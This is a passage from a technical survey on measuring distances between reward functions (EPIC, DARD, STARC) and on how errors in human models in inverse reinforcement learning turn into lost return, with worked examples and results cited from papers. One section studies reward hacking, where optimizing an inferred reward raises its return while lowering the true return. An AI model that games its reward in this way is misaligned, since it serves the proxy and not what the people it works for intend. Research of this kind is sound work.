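Potential shaping assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state. It then pays the agent for moving to a higher potential and charges it for moving to a lower one:

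$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Over a whole run, the $\Phi(s')$ term from each step cancels the $\Phi(s)$ term from the next, leaving only $-\Phi(s_0)$. Every policy's return therefore shifts by the same amount, which depends only on where the agent starts. Adding a constant $c$ to every reward is a special case, with $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.

For example, an agent in a corridor with a start, a middle and a goal earns 1 for entering the goal and then stays there. Here $\gamma = 0.9$, and the potential is 1 in the middle and 0 elsewhere.

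| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Start to middle | 0 | 0.9 |
| Middle to goal | 1 | 0 |
| Middle back to start | 0 | −1 |
| Waiting in the middle | 0 | −0.1 |

Walking straight to the goal earns 0.9 under both rewards, and pacing back and forth or waiting forever in the middle earns 0 under both. These totals match even though the shaped reward looks badly wrong, since it gives nothing for reaching the goal.

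Redistribution over next states changes $R(s,a,s')$ for individual next states but keeps the expected reward of each action in each state the same. If an action leads to X or Y with equal probability, a reward of 1 for X and 0 for Y is equivalent to 0.5 for each. The reward for an impossible transition can take any value. Unlike shaping, redistribution depends on the environment's transition probabilities, so these two reward functions are no longer equivalent if X becomes more likely than Y.

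Skalse and Abate proved that this list is complete. Two rewards rank all policies in the same order in a given environment if and only if some combination of potential shaping, redistribution and positive scaling turns one into the other.

### EPIC

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that is unaffected by shaping and scale. The usual test of an inferred reward was to train a policy on it and score that policy with the true reward. A bad score can mean either a bad reward or failed training, and a good score applies only to the environment used. Suppose a person prefers A to B and B to C, but the inferred reward ranks them A, C, B. An agent that can reach all three goes to A and passes the test. If A is out of reach after deployment, the agent goes to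 C, the worst option.

EPIC first canonicalizes each reward, which means replacing it with a standard version that is the same for all shaped variants:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big].$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states and $A$ is an action, all drawn independently from fixed distributions. Raising the potential of $s$ lowers the reward for leaving $s$ and the average of that reward by the same amount, so the change cancels when the formula subtracts the average. The potential of $s'$ cancels in a similar way.

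The second step computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two canonicalized rewards over a chosen coverage distribution of transitions and converts it to the Pearson distance $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$. Equivalent rewards have distance 0 and opposite rewards have distance 1. A correlation of 0.9 gives a distance of 0.22, and even a correlation of 0.99 gives 0.07.

Gleave and colleagues proved that the regret from maximizing $\hat R$ is at most

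$$\frac{16\,K\,\|R\|_2}{1-\gamma}\; D_{\text{EPIC}}(R,\hat R),$$

where $\|R\|_2$ measures the overall size of the true reward. The constant $K$ measures coverage. At every time step, the best policies for $R$ and $\hat R$ may make any transition at most $K$ times as probable as the coverage distribution does. For a problem with 32 states and 4 actions, uniform coverage guarantees only that $K$ is at most 4,096. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and $\|R\|_2 = 1$, the multiplier on the distance could then be as large as 1.3 million. Even with perfect coverage, $K = 1$, it would be 320. The bound shows that regret vanishes as the distance goes to zero, but it will rarely give a useful number.

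Gleave and colleagues designed the canonicalization not to use the environment's transition probabilities, so that one measurement would apply to unseen environments. They illustrate the benefit with two rewards on a small grid that contains a cliff. If the agent always moves where it intends to, both rewards have the same best policy. If it sometimes slips, one reward's best policy stays further from the edge than the other's. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, but training on the grid without slipping would reveal no difference.

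A distance of this kind can't also guarantee a minimum regret. In an environment that moves the agent to a random state whatever it does, all policies can have the same expected return, so optimizing even a completely wrong reward causes no regret.

Gleave and colleagues also tested whether EPIC predicts training results in a simulated maze where an agent must get around a wall. They measured distances between reward functions in the original maze, then trained new policies there and in a version with the wall moved.

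| Reward used for training | EPIC distance, random coverage | Expert coverage | Mixed coverage | True return, original maze | True return, altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | −5.2 | −6.6 |
| Fitted to reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 | −6.3 |
| Fitted to comparisons | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 | −5.0 |
| Inferred from demonstrations, states only | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.40 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
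| Inferred from demonstrations, states and actions | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.89 | −30.7 | −29.0 |
| "Mirage" | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.40 | −30.4 | −29.1 |

For the four learned rewards, small EPIC distances went with good returns in both mazes. Gleave and colleagues also built a reward called Mirage to defeat EPIC. It equals the true reward except near a false goal on the far side of the wall, where it gives more reward than the real goal does. Random behaviour rarely reaches the false goal and expert behaviour almost never does, so Mirage looks nearly perfect under either coverage distribution. A mixture of the two exposes the error because it gets round the wall and also wanders. Like held-out accuracy, EPIC can therefore miss an error that the coverage distribution rarely reaches.

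Researchers often compare two rewards by plotting their whole-episode returns against each other. Measuring distance by the correlation between these returns can make equivalent rewards look different when the starting state is random, because shaping then changes the returns by different amounts in different episodes. In a one-dimensional navigation task, this method gave two equivalent rewards a distance of 0.56, while their EPIC distance was no more than 0.001.

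### DARD

EPIC doesn't take the environment's dynamics into account, so its canonicalization evaluates rewards on transitions that can't happen. This is a problem for learned rewards, which may be meaningless on transitions unlike those in their training data. For example, a reward model trained on a household robot's experience may not give a sensible value for teleporting across the room. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues, 2022) addressed this with DARD, which draws next states from a model of the environment instead.

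In Wulfe and colleagues' robot-arm task, under random coverage, a reward fitted to labels led to a return of 82, while one fitted to comparisons led to a return of 33. The EPIC distance to the true reward was nevertheless smaller for the reward fitted to comparisons (0.165) than for the one fitted to labels (0.182). DARD ranked them correctly, with distances of 0.064 for comparisons and 0.050 for labels. However, DARD has no regret bound, and Wulfe and colleagues found that it works poorly when all nearby transitions have almost the same reward, because noise in the reward model then dominates the comparison.

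### STARC

Skalse and colleagues designed STARC (standardised reward comparison) to remove redistribution as well as shaping and scale. STARC is a family of distances, each computed in three steps.

1. Canonicalize. One way is to fix any policy $\pi$, such as acting at random, and compute
$$c(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S'}\big[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\big],$$
where $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under $\pi$ and $S'$ is the next state drawn from the environment. The result is how much better it is to take action $a$ first than to follow $\pi$ from the start. Averaging over next states removes redistribution, and the $V^\pi$ terms remove shaping.
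2. Normalize. Divide the result by its size, using any norm, so that scale no longer matters. A reward that is zero after the first step stays zero.
3. Measure. Take the distance between the two normalized rewards.

Suppose a chatbot has three possible answers to a single prompt, with true rewards 0, 1 and 2. If the fixed policy answers at random, canonicalizing subtracts the average reward, which gives −1, 0 and 1. Inferred rewards of 10, 30 and 50 become −20, 0 and 20, which match the true rewards after normalization, so the distance is 0. Inferred rewards of 0, 2 and 1 become −1, 1 and 0. Skalse and Abate halve the Euclidean distance between normalized rewards so that opposite rewards are at distance 1, which puts this reward at distance 0.5 from the true one. Maximizing it selects the second answer, which has a true reward of 1 instead of 2, a loss of half the range of true rewards.

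The main theorem says that every STARC distance $d$ is sound. For each environment there is a constant $U$ such that

$$J_R(\pi_1) - J_R(\pi_2) \le U\,\Big(\max_\pi J_R(\pi) - \min_\pi J_R(\pi)\Big)\, d(R,\hat R)$$

whenever $J_{\hat R}(\pi_2) \ge J_{\hat R}(\pi_1)$. The left side is the true return lost by switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$, and the right side compares that loss with the whole range of true returns. Neither policy has to be optimal. The inequality therefore covers a training run that stops early, with $\pi_1$ as the reference policy and $\pi_2$ as the result, provided that the run did not lower the inferred return.

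STARC distances are also complete, meaning that a large distance guarantees a harmful switch exists. For some positive constant $L$, there is always a pair of policies where switching from $\pi_1$ to $\pi_2$ does not lower the inferred return but lowers the true return by at least a fraction $L \cdot d(R,\hat R)$ of its range. Training may never make that switch, so a large distance does not prove that optimization will do harm.

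Soundness and completeness together determine the measure up to constant factors. Let $W$ be the largest fraction of the true range that any switch of policy can lose without lowering the inferred return. If $d_1$ is complete and $d_2$ is sound, then $L_1 d_1 \le W \le U_2 d_2$, so $d_1$ is at most $U_2/L_1$ times $d_2$. Swapping their roles gives a bound in the other direction. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that any measure with both properties gives distance zero to exactly those pairs of rewards that rank policies identically.

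### How large the constant can be

The soundness inequality has no visible $1/(1-\gamma)$ or coverage factor, but both are inside $U$. The proof applies the uniform bound to the normalized rewards and then converts the result back to the original scale. If the largest entry serves as both the norm and the distance, it gives

$$U = \frac{2K_s}{1-\gamma},$$

where $K_s$ is the largest possible ratio between the size of a canonicalized reward and the range of returns it produces. This ratio is large when some decisions hardly affect the return, for example because they rarely come up.

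Suppose each step has a 0.1% chance of being an emergency, whatever the agent did before. The true reward is 1 for the right response to an emergency, −1 for the wrong one and 0 in ordinary situations. The inferred reward is correct in emergencies, but in ordinary situations it gives 0.002 for turning left and −0.002 for turning right. The distance between the two rewards is 0.002.

Suppose one policy responds correctly to emergencies and otherwise turns right, while another responds wrongly to emergencies and otherwise turns left. The second has the higher inferred return because ordinary situations are 999 times as common. Switching from the first to the second loses the entire range of true returns, and the inequality has to cover every switch that does not lower the inferred return, so $U$ must be at least 500. Fully maximizing the inferred reward would still do no harm, since the best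 policy for it also handles emergencies correctly.

Changing the norm can't remove the problem. Dividing each canonicalized reward by its range of returns makes $K_s = 1$, so $U$ is 200 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The distance in the example then rises from 0.002 to about 3.3, and the bound guarantees nothing. A small STARC distance is therefore reassuring only if one also knows $U$ for that environment, and distances from different environments are not directly comparable.

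### How well the distances predict regret

Skalse and colleagues compared 223 measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated problems with 32 states, 4 actions and $\gamma = 0.95$. For each pair, they found the best policy for each reward and calculated how much it lost under the other reward, as a fraction of the range of returns. They averaged the two losses to get the regret, then correlated it with each measure.

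| Changes removed before measuring | Correlation with regret, Euclidean norms | Lowest and highest over all norms tried |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.304 | 0.296 to 0.333 |
| Scale only | 0.618 | −0.05 to 0.63 |
| Scale and shaping (EPIC) | 0.778 | 0.05 to 0.83 |
| Scale and shaping (DARD) | 0.782 | 0.10 to 0.86 |
| Scale and shaping, using $V^\pi$ | 0.782 | −0.04 to 0.88 |
| Scale, shaping and redistribution (STARC) | 0.856 | 0.71 to 0.87 |

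With Euclidean norms, the three ways of removing shaping perform almost equally well, so STARC's advantage seems to come from also removing redistribution. The choice of norm can matter even more. The best measure, at 0.876, removes only scale and shaping but weights each transition by its probability, which may have a similar effect to removing redistribution. STARC's practical advantage is that none of its versions did badly. All the problems had the same size and discount factor, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well a distance would predict regret across environments with very different values of $U$.

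Estimating the distance is harder in large environments. Skalse and colleagues tried a STARC distance in Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states and actions. They had to estimate $V^\pi$ with a neural network and the norms by sampling. On their scale, opposite rewards are at distance 2 and unrelated ones at about 1.4.

| Reward compared with the true one | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
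| True reward with potential shaping | 0.90 |
| True reward plus a second, less important target | 1.26 |
| Random reward | 1.38 |
| Negative of the true reward | 1.71 |

The estimated distances are in the right order, but the first should be exactly 0 and the last exactly 2. Skalse and colleagues think the estimates are off because they add up absolute values, so noise can't cancel. Such estimates can rank candidate rewards, but putting them into the soundness inequality would give a meaningless bound.

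### When the deployment dynamics are unknown

Skalse and colleagues argue that EPIC's regret bound compares the loss with the wrong quantity, $\|R\|_2$. This norm can be huge even when the range of returns is tiny, so a loss that is small relative to it may be everything the agent could have gained.

They prove that EPIC is not sound in any environment. Start with two opposite rewards, shrink both, and add the same large redistribution term to each. The term changes no policy's return by a different amount from any other's, so the rewards still rank policies in opposite orders. But the shared term now dominates the correlation, and the EPIC distance can be as close to zero as one likes. For instance, both rewards might assign the same large values to impossible transitions. (The proof assumes that EPIC uses the same distributions for canonicalizing and for measuring the correlation.)

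EPIC can also exaggerate a difference. Suppose two reward functions are positive for one action in one state and zero everywhere else. The first gives more reward if the action leads to X, and the second gives more if it leads to Y. In any given environment, the action's expected reward is positive under both, so they rank policies identically, but EPIC gives them a positive distance.

Still, EPIC has an advantage when nobody knows the deployment dynamics. Skalse and colleagues extended its bound to any pair of policies, with a constant that is the same for all transition probabilities and starting states. STARC has no such guarantee, because redistribution that is harmless in one environment can matter in another. Skalse and colleagues recommend computing STARC with the dynamics of the environment where the agent will be used, which is good advice if one can sample from that environment.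 Otherwise EPIC is the better choice, though its bound limits only the absolute loss, not the loss as a share of the available return.

### Rewards that are safe under every policy change

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when an inferred reward is completely safe to optimize. They call two rewards unhackable if no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A reward that gives every policy the same return is unhackable when paired with any other reward. If neither reward is of this kind, they proved, the two are unhackable over the set of all policies only if they rank all policies identically, which requires a STARC distance of exactly zero.

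Returns are linear in the occupancy measure, so each reward defines a direction in which its return rises fastest. If two rewards have different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. Considering only policies with nearly the highest inferred return, or only nearly deterministic ones, does not rule out such a change.

There are exceptions if only finitely many policies are possible. Suppose a robot chooses which rooms to clean in a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and the true reward is 1 for each clean room. An inferred reward that gives 1 for each clean room except the kitchen is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores strictly higher than another on one reward and strictly lower on the other. An inferred reward that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic above cleaning the other two rooms,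 which has a higher true reward.

Allowing random policies makes even the first inferred reward hackable. A robot that cleans only the attic, and does so 90% of the time, has an inferred return and a true return of 0.9. One that always cleans just the kitchen has a lower inferred return, 0, but a higher true return, 1.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues acknowledge that their definition may be too strict, because it counts a reward as hackable if it undervalues some elaborate good behaviour that training would never have found. They also stress that a hackable reward won't necessarily lead to hacking. The definition from Laidlaw and colleagues, which depends only on whether the optimized policy does worse than the reference policy, is easier to satisfy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired reward meets this weaker standard.

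### Which measure to use

The right measure depends mainly on what one knows about the environment.

| Measure | What it needs besides the two rewards | When to use it |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Broad distributions over states, actions and transitions | The deployment dynamics are unknown, and the rewards are meaningful even on unusual transitions |
| DARD | A good transition model and a coverage distribution | Comparing learned rewards in a known environment that won't change much |
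| STARC, estimated | Samples from the deployment environment and an estimate of $V^\pi$ | Ranking candidate rewards for that environment |
| STARC, exact | All transition probabilities, and $U$ for a numerical bound | Small problems and theoretical work |

All of them also need the true reward, which is available only in experiments. Gleave and colleagues suggest a partial substitute. If a carefully built stand-in is known to be within EPIC distance $\eta$ of the true reward, any candidate's distance from the true reward is at most $\eta$ more than its distance from the stand-in. Without a stand-in, one can look for clusters among rewards learned by different methods. Gleave and colleagues consider larger clusters more likely to be correct, but methods that make the same mistake would cluster together too.

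A chatbot that answers single prompts has no later states over which to redistribute rewards, so shaping only adds a constant for each prompt, and canonicalizing subtracts each prompt's average reward. With Euclidean norms, the STARC distance then depends only on the correlation between the centered rewards. In practice that correlation comes from a sample, and a high value on the reference policy's responses guarantees little, as in the earlier best-of-100 example. As in the maze, it helps to use a sample that also includes responses from policies optimized for the inferred reward.

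## Tracing an error in the human model through to the policy

A wrong human model leads to a wrong reward however much data the analyst has, so caution based on sampling error does not help.

Suppose a driver brakes early because they underestimate their car's brakes. An analyst who assumes that the driver knows the car will infer a strong dislike of being near other cars, and a policy trained on that reward may leave such large gaps that it can never merge. To measure the effect of a mistake like this, one has to trace it from the assumed behaviour to the inferred reward, and then to the policy's true return.

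### From the assumed behaviour to the reward

Hong and colleagues consider rewards with unknown parameters $\theta$ and ask how far the inferred parameters $\hat\theta$ can be from the true ones. Write $p_\theta(a\mid s)$ for what a person with reward $\theta$ actually does and $q_\theta(a \mid s)$ for what the analyst assumes they do. The error in the human model is then

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,q_\theta(\cdot\mid s)\big)\big],$$

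averaged over the states that the person visits. If the person picks each of two options half the time and the model predicts 57% for one of them, this error is about 0.01.

Their instability theorem gives a discouraging result for any problem with continuous actions, any assumed model and any data set. The person's behavior could be arbitrarily close to the model, in every state and for every reward, while the squared error in $\hat\theta$ is more than half the largest possible. This holds even though the theorem requires each observed action to be the person's most likely one.

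In one of their examples, a person picks a number $a$ between 0 and 1, the reward is $a^\theta(1-a)^{1-\theta}$, and the analyst sees a single choice close to 1. A high $\theta$ favours high numbers, so the analyst infers that $\theta$ is near 1. But $\theta$ could be near 0 if the person chooses numbers in a tiny interval around the observed one a billion times as often as the model predicts. If the interval is $10^{-12}$ wide, they still pick a number in it only about 6 times in 10,000, and the KL divergence between their actual behaviour and the model's prediction is about 0.01.

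The construction works because the analyst has seen only the unusual behavior. In a large sample, more than 99.9% of the choices would be ordinary ones that point to a low $\theta$. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is adversarial and that its data may not represent what the person usually does.

They also prove a stability theorem, which assumes that the actual and the assumed behaviour are both strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. For the assumed behaviour, this means that some constant $c > 0$ satisfies

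$$\log q_{\theta'}(a\mid s) \le \log q_{\theta}(a\mid s) + \nabla_\theta \log q_\theta(a\mid s)\cdot(\theta'-\theta) - \frac{c}{2}\|\theta'-\theta\|^2$$

for every state, action and pair of parameter values. In other words, if one plots the log-probability of an action against the reward parameters, the graph curves downwards everywhere, at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature $c$. The expected squared error, averaged over data sets, is then bounded by

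$$\mathbb{E}\big[\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\,\text{KL}.$$

This leaves out sampling noise, because Hong and colleagues assume that maximum likelihood with the correct human model would recover $\theta$ exactly.

With unlimited data, the bound has a short proof. Maximum likelihood picks the $\hat\theta$ whose predicted behaviour has the smallest KL divergence from the person's actual behaviour. By strong log-concavity, the divergence at any other $\theta'$ is larger by at least $\frac{c}{2}\|\theta'-\hat\theta\|^2$. At the true $\theta$ the divergence equals KL, so the increase from $\hat\theta$ to $\theta$ cannot exceed KL, which gives $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|^2 \le 2\,\text{KL}/c$. This version of the proof needs strong log-concavity only for the assumed behaviour, a condition the analyst can check.

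The constant $c$ measures how much the analyst can learn about the reward from a person's choices. In a one-step Boltzmann model with $\beta = 1$ and reward $\theta\cdot\phi(a)$, where $\phi(a)$ lists the features of option $a$, $c$ is the variance of the features across the predicted choices, in the direction where they vary least. If a single feature is 1 for one option and −1 for the other, $c$ is 1 when the model predicts an even split but 0.19 when it predicts 95% against 5%. If some feature is the same for every option, no positive $c$ exists.

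Problems with several steps can violate log-concavity in a different way. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid in which the value of going up is the larger of $\theta$ and $10-\theta$. Going up is best only when $\theta$ is below 4 or above 6, so someone who goes up might have a low or a high $\theta$.

They also bound KL for two common biases. In one, the person has a mistaken idea of the dynamics, and $\Delta_P$ is the largest total difference between the next-state probabilities that the person believes in and those that the analyst assumes. In the other, the person discounts the future with a factor $\gamma_H$ while the analyst assumes $\gamma$. With $|A|$ actions and rewards of size at most $R_{\max}$, the bounds are

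$$\text{KL} \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta_P \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{KL} \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma_H)}\,|\gamma-\gamma_H|.$$

These bounds are loose. With four actions, $R_{\max} = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, a $\Delta_P of 0.01 gives a bound of 8. By comparison, the KL divergence is only 4.6 for a person who always takes an action to which the model gives a probability of 1%. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality, gives a tighter bound: the KL divergence between two Boltzmann policies with $\beta = 1$ is at most half the square of the largest difference between their $Q$ values. This lowers the bound in the example from 8 to about 0.4, and the new bound shrinks with the square of $\Delta_P$.

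### Tests with simulated and real people

Hong and colleagues tested whether more natural biases behave as the stability theorem predicts. In three small grids, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or a nearer waypoint worth 1, and could get trapped in lava on the way. The analyst knew everything except the value of the goal. Moves went astray 30% of the time. The person either underestimated that risk or discounted the future too heavily.

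As the bias grew, KL and the error in the inferred value of the goal rose together, without sudden jumps. The same misjudgement of the risk caused a larger reward error in one grid than in the others, but KL was also higher there. KL was therefore a better predictor of the reward error than the size of the bias.

The second set of tests used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player lands a spacecraft on a pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. Simulated players who misjudged the thrusters or were still learning the game produced the same pattern.

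Ten people then played a simplified version. They tended not to allow for gravity and crashed before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate their pooled play and treated it as the true model of human play. The assumed model mixed near-optimal play with this network, and the reward error fell as the network's share rose.

These results are encouraging but narrow. Each test had only one unknown number, and the mixture improved the human model by moving it straight towards the right answer. A real attempt to improve a human model may fix one bias and leave another. Hong and colleagues also measured errors in the inferred reward but not the return of policies trained on it.

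*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with natural biases such as optimism, short-sightedness and loss aversion. It found that treating a systematically biased person as merely noisy could give a worse estimate of the reward than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. This is consistent with the stability theorem, since a strong bias can make KL large. A model with the right type of bias but the wrong strength still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality.

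Biases can even be useful to an analyst who models them correctly. Chan and colleagues give the example of a driver who is about to merge. A rational driver does the same thing whether or not they care about speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake, so the short-sighted driver's behaviour gives the analyst information about the reward.

### From the reward to lost return

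Hong and colleagues trace the error only as far as the reward parameters, but their theorem combines easily with the uniform bound on regret. The derivation below is new and does not appear in their paper.

Suppose that the reward is linear in known features, $R(s,a) = \theta\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and that $\|\phi(s,a)\|\le 1$ everywhere. The reward error in any state is then at most $\|\hat\theta-\theta\|$, so the regret is at most $2\|\hat\theta-\theta\|/(1-\gamma)$. The average of a quantity is at most its root mean square, which the stability theorem bounds. Therefore

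$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le \frac{2}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{2\,\text{KL}}{c}}.$$

With $c = 1$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and KL = 0.01, the bound is 2.83. If rewards range from −1 to 1, returns range from −10 to 10, so the bound is 14% of the range. Lowering $c$ to 0.19 raises the bound to 6.5.

Reducing KL to a quarter of its value halves the regret bound, from 2.83 to 1.41. KL is roughly quadratic in the error of the predicted probabilities, so halving that error roughly halves the bound. For example, if the person chooses each of two options half the time, a KL of 0.01 corresponds to a prediction of 57% and a KL of 0.0025 to one of 53.5%.

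If the features keep a norm of at most 1 and the discount factor is known, the bound holds under any dynamics, because these two conditions limit how much a new environment can amplify the error. The bound also requires a correct list of features, which must vary enough in the person's choices to give a reasonable $c$. It does not extend to a neural network that can assign a value to each input independently.

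### How a tiny error can reverse the reward

Skalse and Abate, by contrast, prove that no continuous human model is robust to small perturbations of behaviour. However small a change in behaviour one allows, there are two rewards for which the model predicts behaviour that differs by less than that, but which rank policies in opposite orders. The Boltzmann model is continuous, so the theorem covers it.

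The simplest example is a person who is almost indifferent between two options. With $\beta = 1$, someone who prefers A to B by 0.004 picks A 50.1% of the time, and someone who prefers B by the same amount picks A 49.9% of the time. A slight habit of choosing the option on the right could make the first person's choices match the second's, and an analyst who didn't account for the habit would then infer the reverse of the true preference.

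Requiring rewards to have a certain size does not exclude such cases, because a reward can be large in ways that leave behaviour unchanged. For example, adding the same large potential-shaping term to two tiny, opposite rewards makes both large, but the person still acts almost at random under either.

Skalse and Abate also prove that even a slightly wrong discount factor can ruin the inference. Suppose an agent can go from a start to a goal directly or through a middle state. Add $0.90x$ to the reward for the step from start to middle, and subtract $x$ from the reward for the step from middle to goal. At a discount factor of 0.90 the two changes cancel, so every value of $x$ fits the person's behaviour equally well. But if the correct discount factor is 0.89, the changes add $0.01x$ to the detour's value, which is 10 when $x = 1{,}000$ and $-10$ when $x = -1{,}000$. The analyst's choice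 among equally good fits can therefore decide which route looks better.

A small mistake about the dynamics has a similar effect. Suppose an action leads to X or Y, and the analyst believes each has a 50% probability. Rewards of 50 for X and −50 for Y then average zero, just like rewards of zero for both. If the probability of X is really 51%, the first pair averages 1, and rewards of −50 for X and 50 for Y average −1. A mistake about one action in one state is enough for the theorem to apply.

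In both cases, the STARC distance between the true and the inferred reward can reach at least 0.5, on a scale where 0 means the two rewards rank policies the same way and 1 means they rank them in the opposite order. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 between the standardized rewards. Skalse and Abate call this nearly orthogonal, which is slightly exaggerated for a distance of 0.5, but the distance can also be larger.

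### What the disagreement turns on

Part of the disagreement comes from Hong and colleagues' use of Euclidean distance, which Skalse and Abate object to. The example of the person who hardly cares shows that the two sets of results are compatible. The inferred preference is reversed, but the parameter error is tiny. The loss is also tiny in absolute terms, although it equals everything the analyst could have gained.

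They also object to the assumption that a unique reward fits the data best, and to strong log-concavity, which they call opaque and largely unexamined. These objections are closely related, because if two rewards differ only by potential shaping, the person behaves the same way under both, so the log-probabilities are flat in that direction and $c$ is zero. Strong log-concavity therefore excludes exactly the ambiguity that the theorems about discounting and dynamics rely on. It is plausible when only the position of a landing pad is unknown, but impossible when the reward has a free entry for every transition.

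However, Skalse and Abate require a human model to work for every reward in the allowed set. A single bad pair of rewards makes the model fail, even if nobody has such preferences and no learning method would infer them. The examples with $x = 1{,}000$ and rewards of 50 and −50 depend on large terms that almost cancel. If every reward must lie between −1 and 1, $|x|$ is at most 2, and an error of 0.01 in the discount factor changes the value of the detour by at most 0.02.

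A similar restriction avoids the problem raised by the perturbation theorem. For a Boltzmann model, it is enough to assume that preferences are neither so weak that people choose almost at random nor so strong that they almost always choose the best option. Then a small enough change in behaviour implies a small change in the ranking of policies. This is because, as Skalse and Abate note, Boltzmann behaviour stays the same only under potential shaping and redistribution of reward over next states, and neither affects the ranking.

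They allow for this kind of argument themselves. If the true reward probably belongs to some smaller set, such as simple rewards, and the learning method also searches that set, robustness on it is enough for a guarantee that holds with high probability. Nobody has shown that real people's preferences form such a set for the standard human models. The theorems rule out a general guarantee, but the experiments by Hong and colleagues show that some tasks with few unknowns are benign.

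### When a wrong temperature is harmless

Some mistakes about the person do not change the ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for the parameter $\beta$ in the Boltzmann model. Behaviour in this model depends only on the product of $\beta$ and the reward, so an analyst who assumes half the true $\beta$ infers twice the true reward, which has the same best policy.

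The scale does matter if the analyst optimizes with a fixed KL penalty, because the optimal policy depends on $\hat R/\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. Doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Suppose a strange answer and the normal one are equally good, but the inferred reward overrates the strange one by 0.3. If the reference policy gives the strange answer 1% of the time and $\lambda = 0.1$, the optimized policy gives it 17% of the time. If the analyst assumes half the true $\beta$, the inferred reward doubles and the figure rises to 80%. A penalty weight that worked for one reward model may be far too weak for another with a different scale.

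Rescaling is harmless only if the error in $\beta$ is the same everywhere. Suppose people judge short answers carefully and long ones carelessly, but the analyst assumes one $\beta$ for both. The inferred reward understates differences between long answers relative to those between short ones. It still ranks the long answers correctly among themselves, but it can get the trade-off wrong in a task where improving one kind of answer makes the other worse.

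### Moving the reward to new dynamics

Mistakes about discounting or dynamics can cancel if the analyst infers and optimizes the reward under the same wrong assumptions. Suppose a person follows a Boltzmann policy for the true reward, and the inferred reward is flexible enough to fit their behaviour exactly. The action they choose most often then has the highest $Q$ value both for the true reward under the right assumptions and for the inferred reward under the wrong ones. Fully optimizing the inferred reward under those wrong assumptions therefore selects the correct action.

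This protection disappears in a new environment. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the same point about ambiguity. Even with a correct human model, choosing among rewards that fit equally well is harmless in the original environment but can matter in another.

Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with a slippery grid, where a robot that tries to go right moves straight right, up and right, or down and right, each with probability 1/3. Moves in the other directions slip in the same way. One reward function gives 1 for any move to the right, straight or diagonal. A second gives −1 for a straight move to the right and 2 for a diagonal one. Both give the opposite amounts for moves to the left. Trying to go right earns an average of 1 under both functions, so a person's behaviour on the slippery grid cannot distinguish them. If the floor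 is dry, only straight moves occur, and the best policy goes right under the first function but left under the second.

New dynamics can also amplify an ordinary error, as in this extreme case of poor coverage. Suppose a person crosses a loading bay once in 1,000 steps, and the inferred reward for being there is 0.1 too high. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the error raises the inferred return of their behaviour by about 0.01. If a robot in another warehouse can park in its loading bay, the same error adds 0.1 at every step, or 10 in total, and the robot may stay there permanently.

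Several papers from 2026 bound the regret of a reward that moves to new dynamics. Hao and colleagues show that the regret is at most a constant times the error in the estimated $Q$ values of the target environment:

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{B\sqrt{|A|\,\kappa}}{(1-\gamma)\,\tau\sqrt{p_{\min}}}\;\|\hat Q - Q\|.$$

Here $B$ is the largest $Q$ value, $\kappa$ measures how well the target data cover the best policy, $\tau$ is the target temperature and $p_{\min}$ is the smallest probability that the best policy gives to any action. Hao and colleagues measure rewards in units of the demonstrator's temperature, so $\tau$ is meaningful only relative to that temperature. With $B = 10$, eight actions, perfect coverage ($\kappa = 1$), $\gamma = 0.9$, $\tau = 0.05$ and $p_{\min} = 0.01$, the constant is about 57,000. Their bound on the $Q$ error shrinks with the fourth root of the amount of data, so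 halving the bound takes 16 times as much data.

Actual regret can change far less than the error in the estimated values. In a sepsis simulator with few expert demonstrations, estimating the reward and the target policy jointly cut the mean squared error of the state values from 83.4 to 6.7. Regret fell only from 0.171 to 0.168, so the policies had similar returns.

Hao and colleagues also need a rule for choosing among rewards that fit the demonstrations equally well. They assume the analyst knows the average reward of some behaviour in every state, for instance that giving no treatment earns zero. If that assumption is wrong, the inferred reward can still fit the demonstrations perfectly but contain a shaping error that becomes harmful in the new environment.

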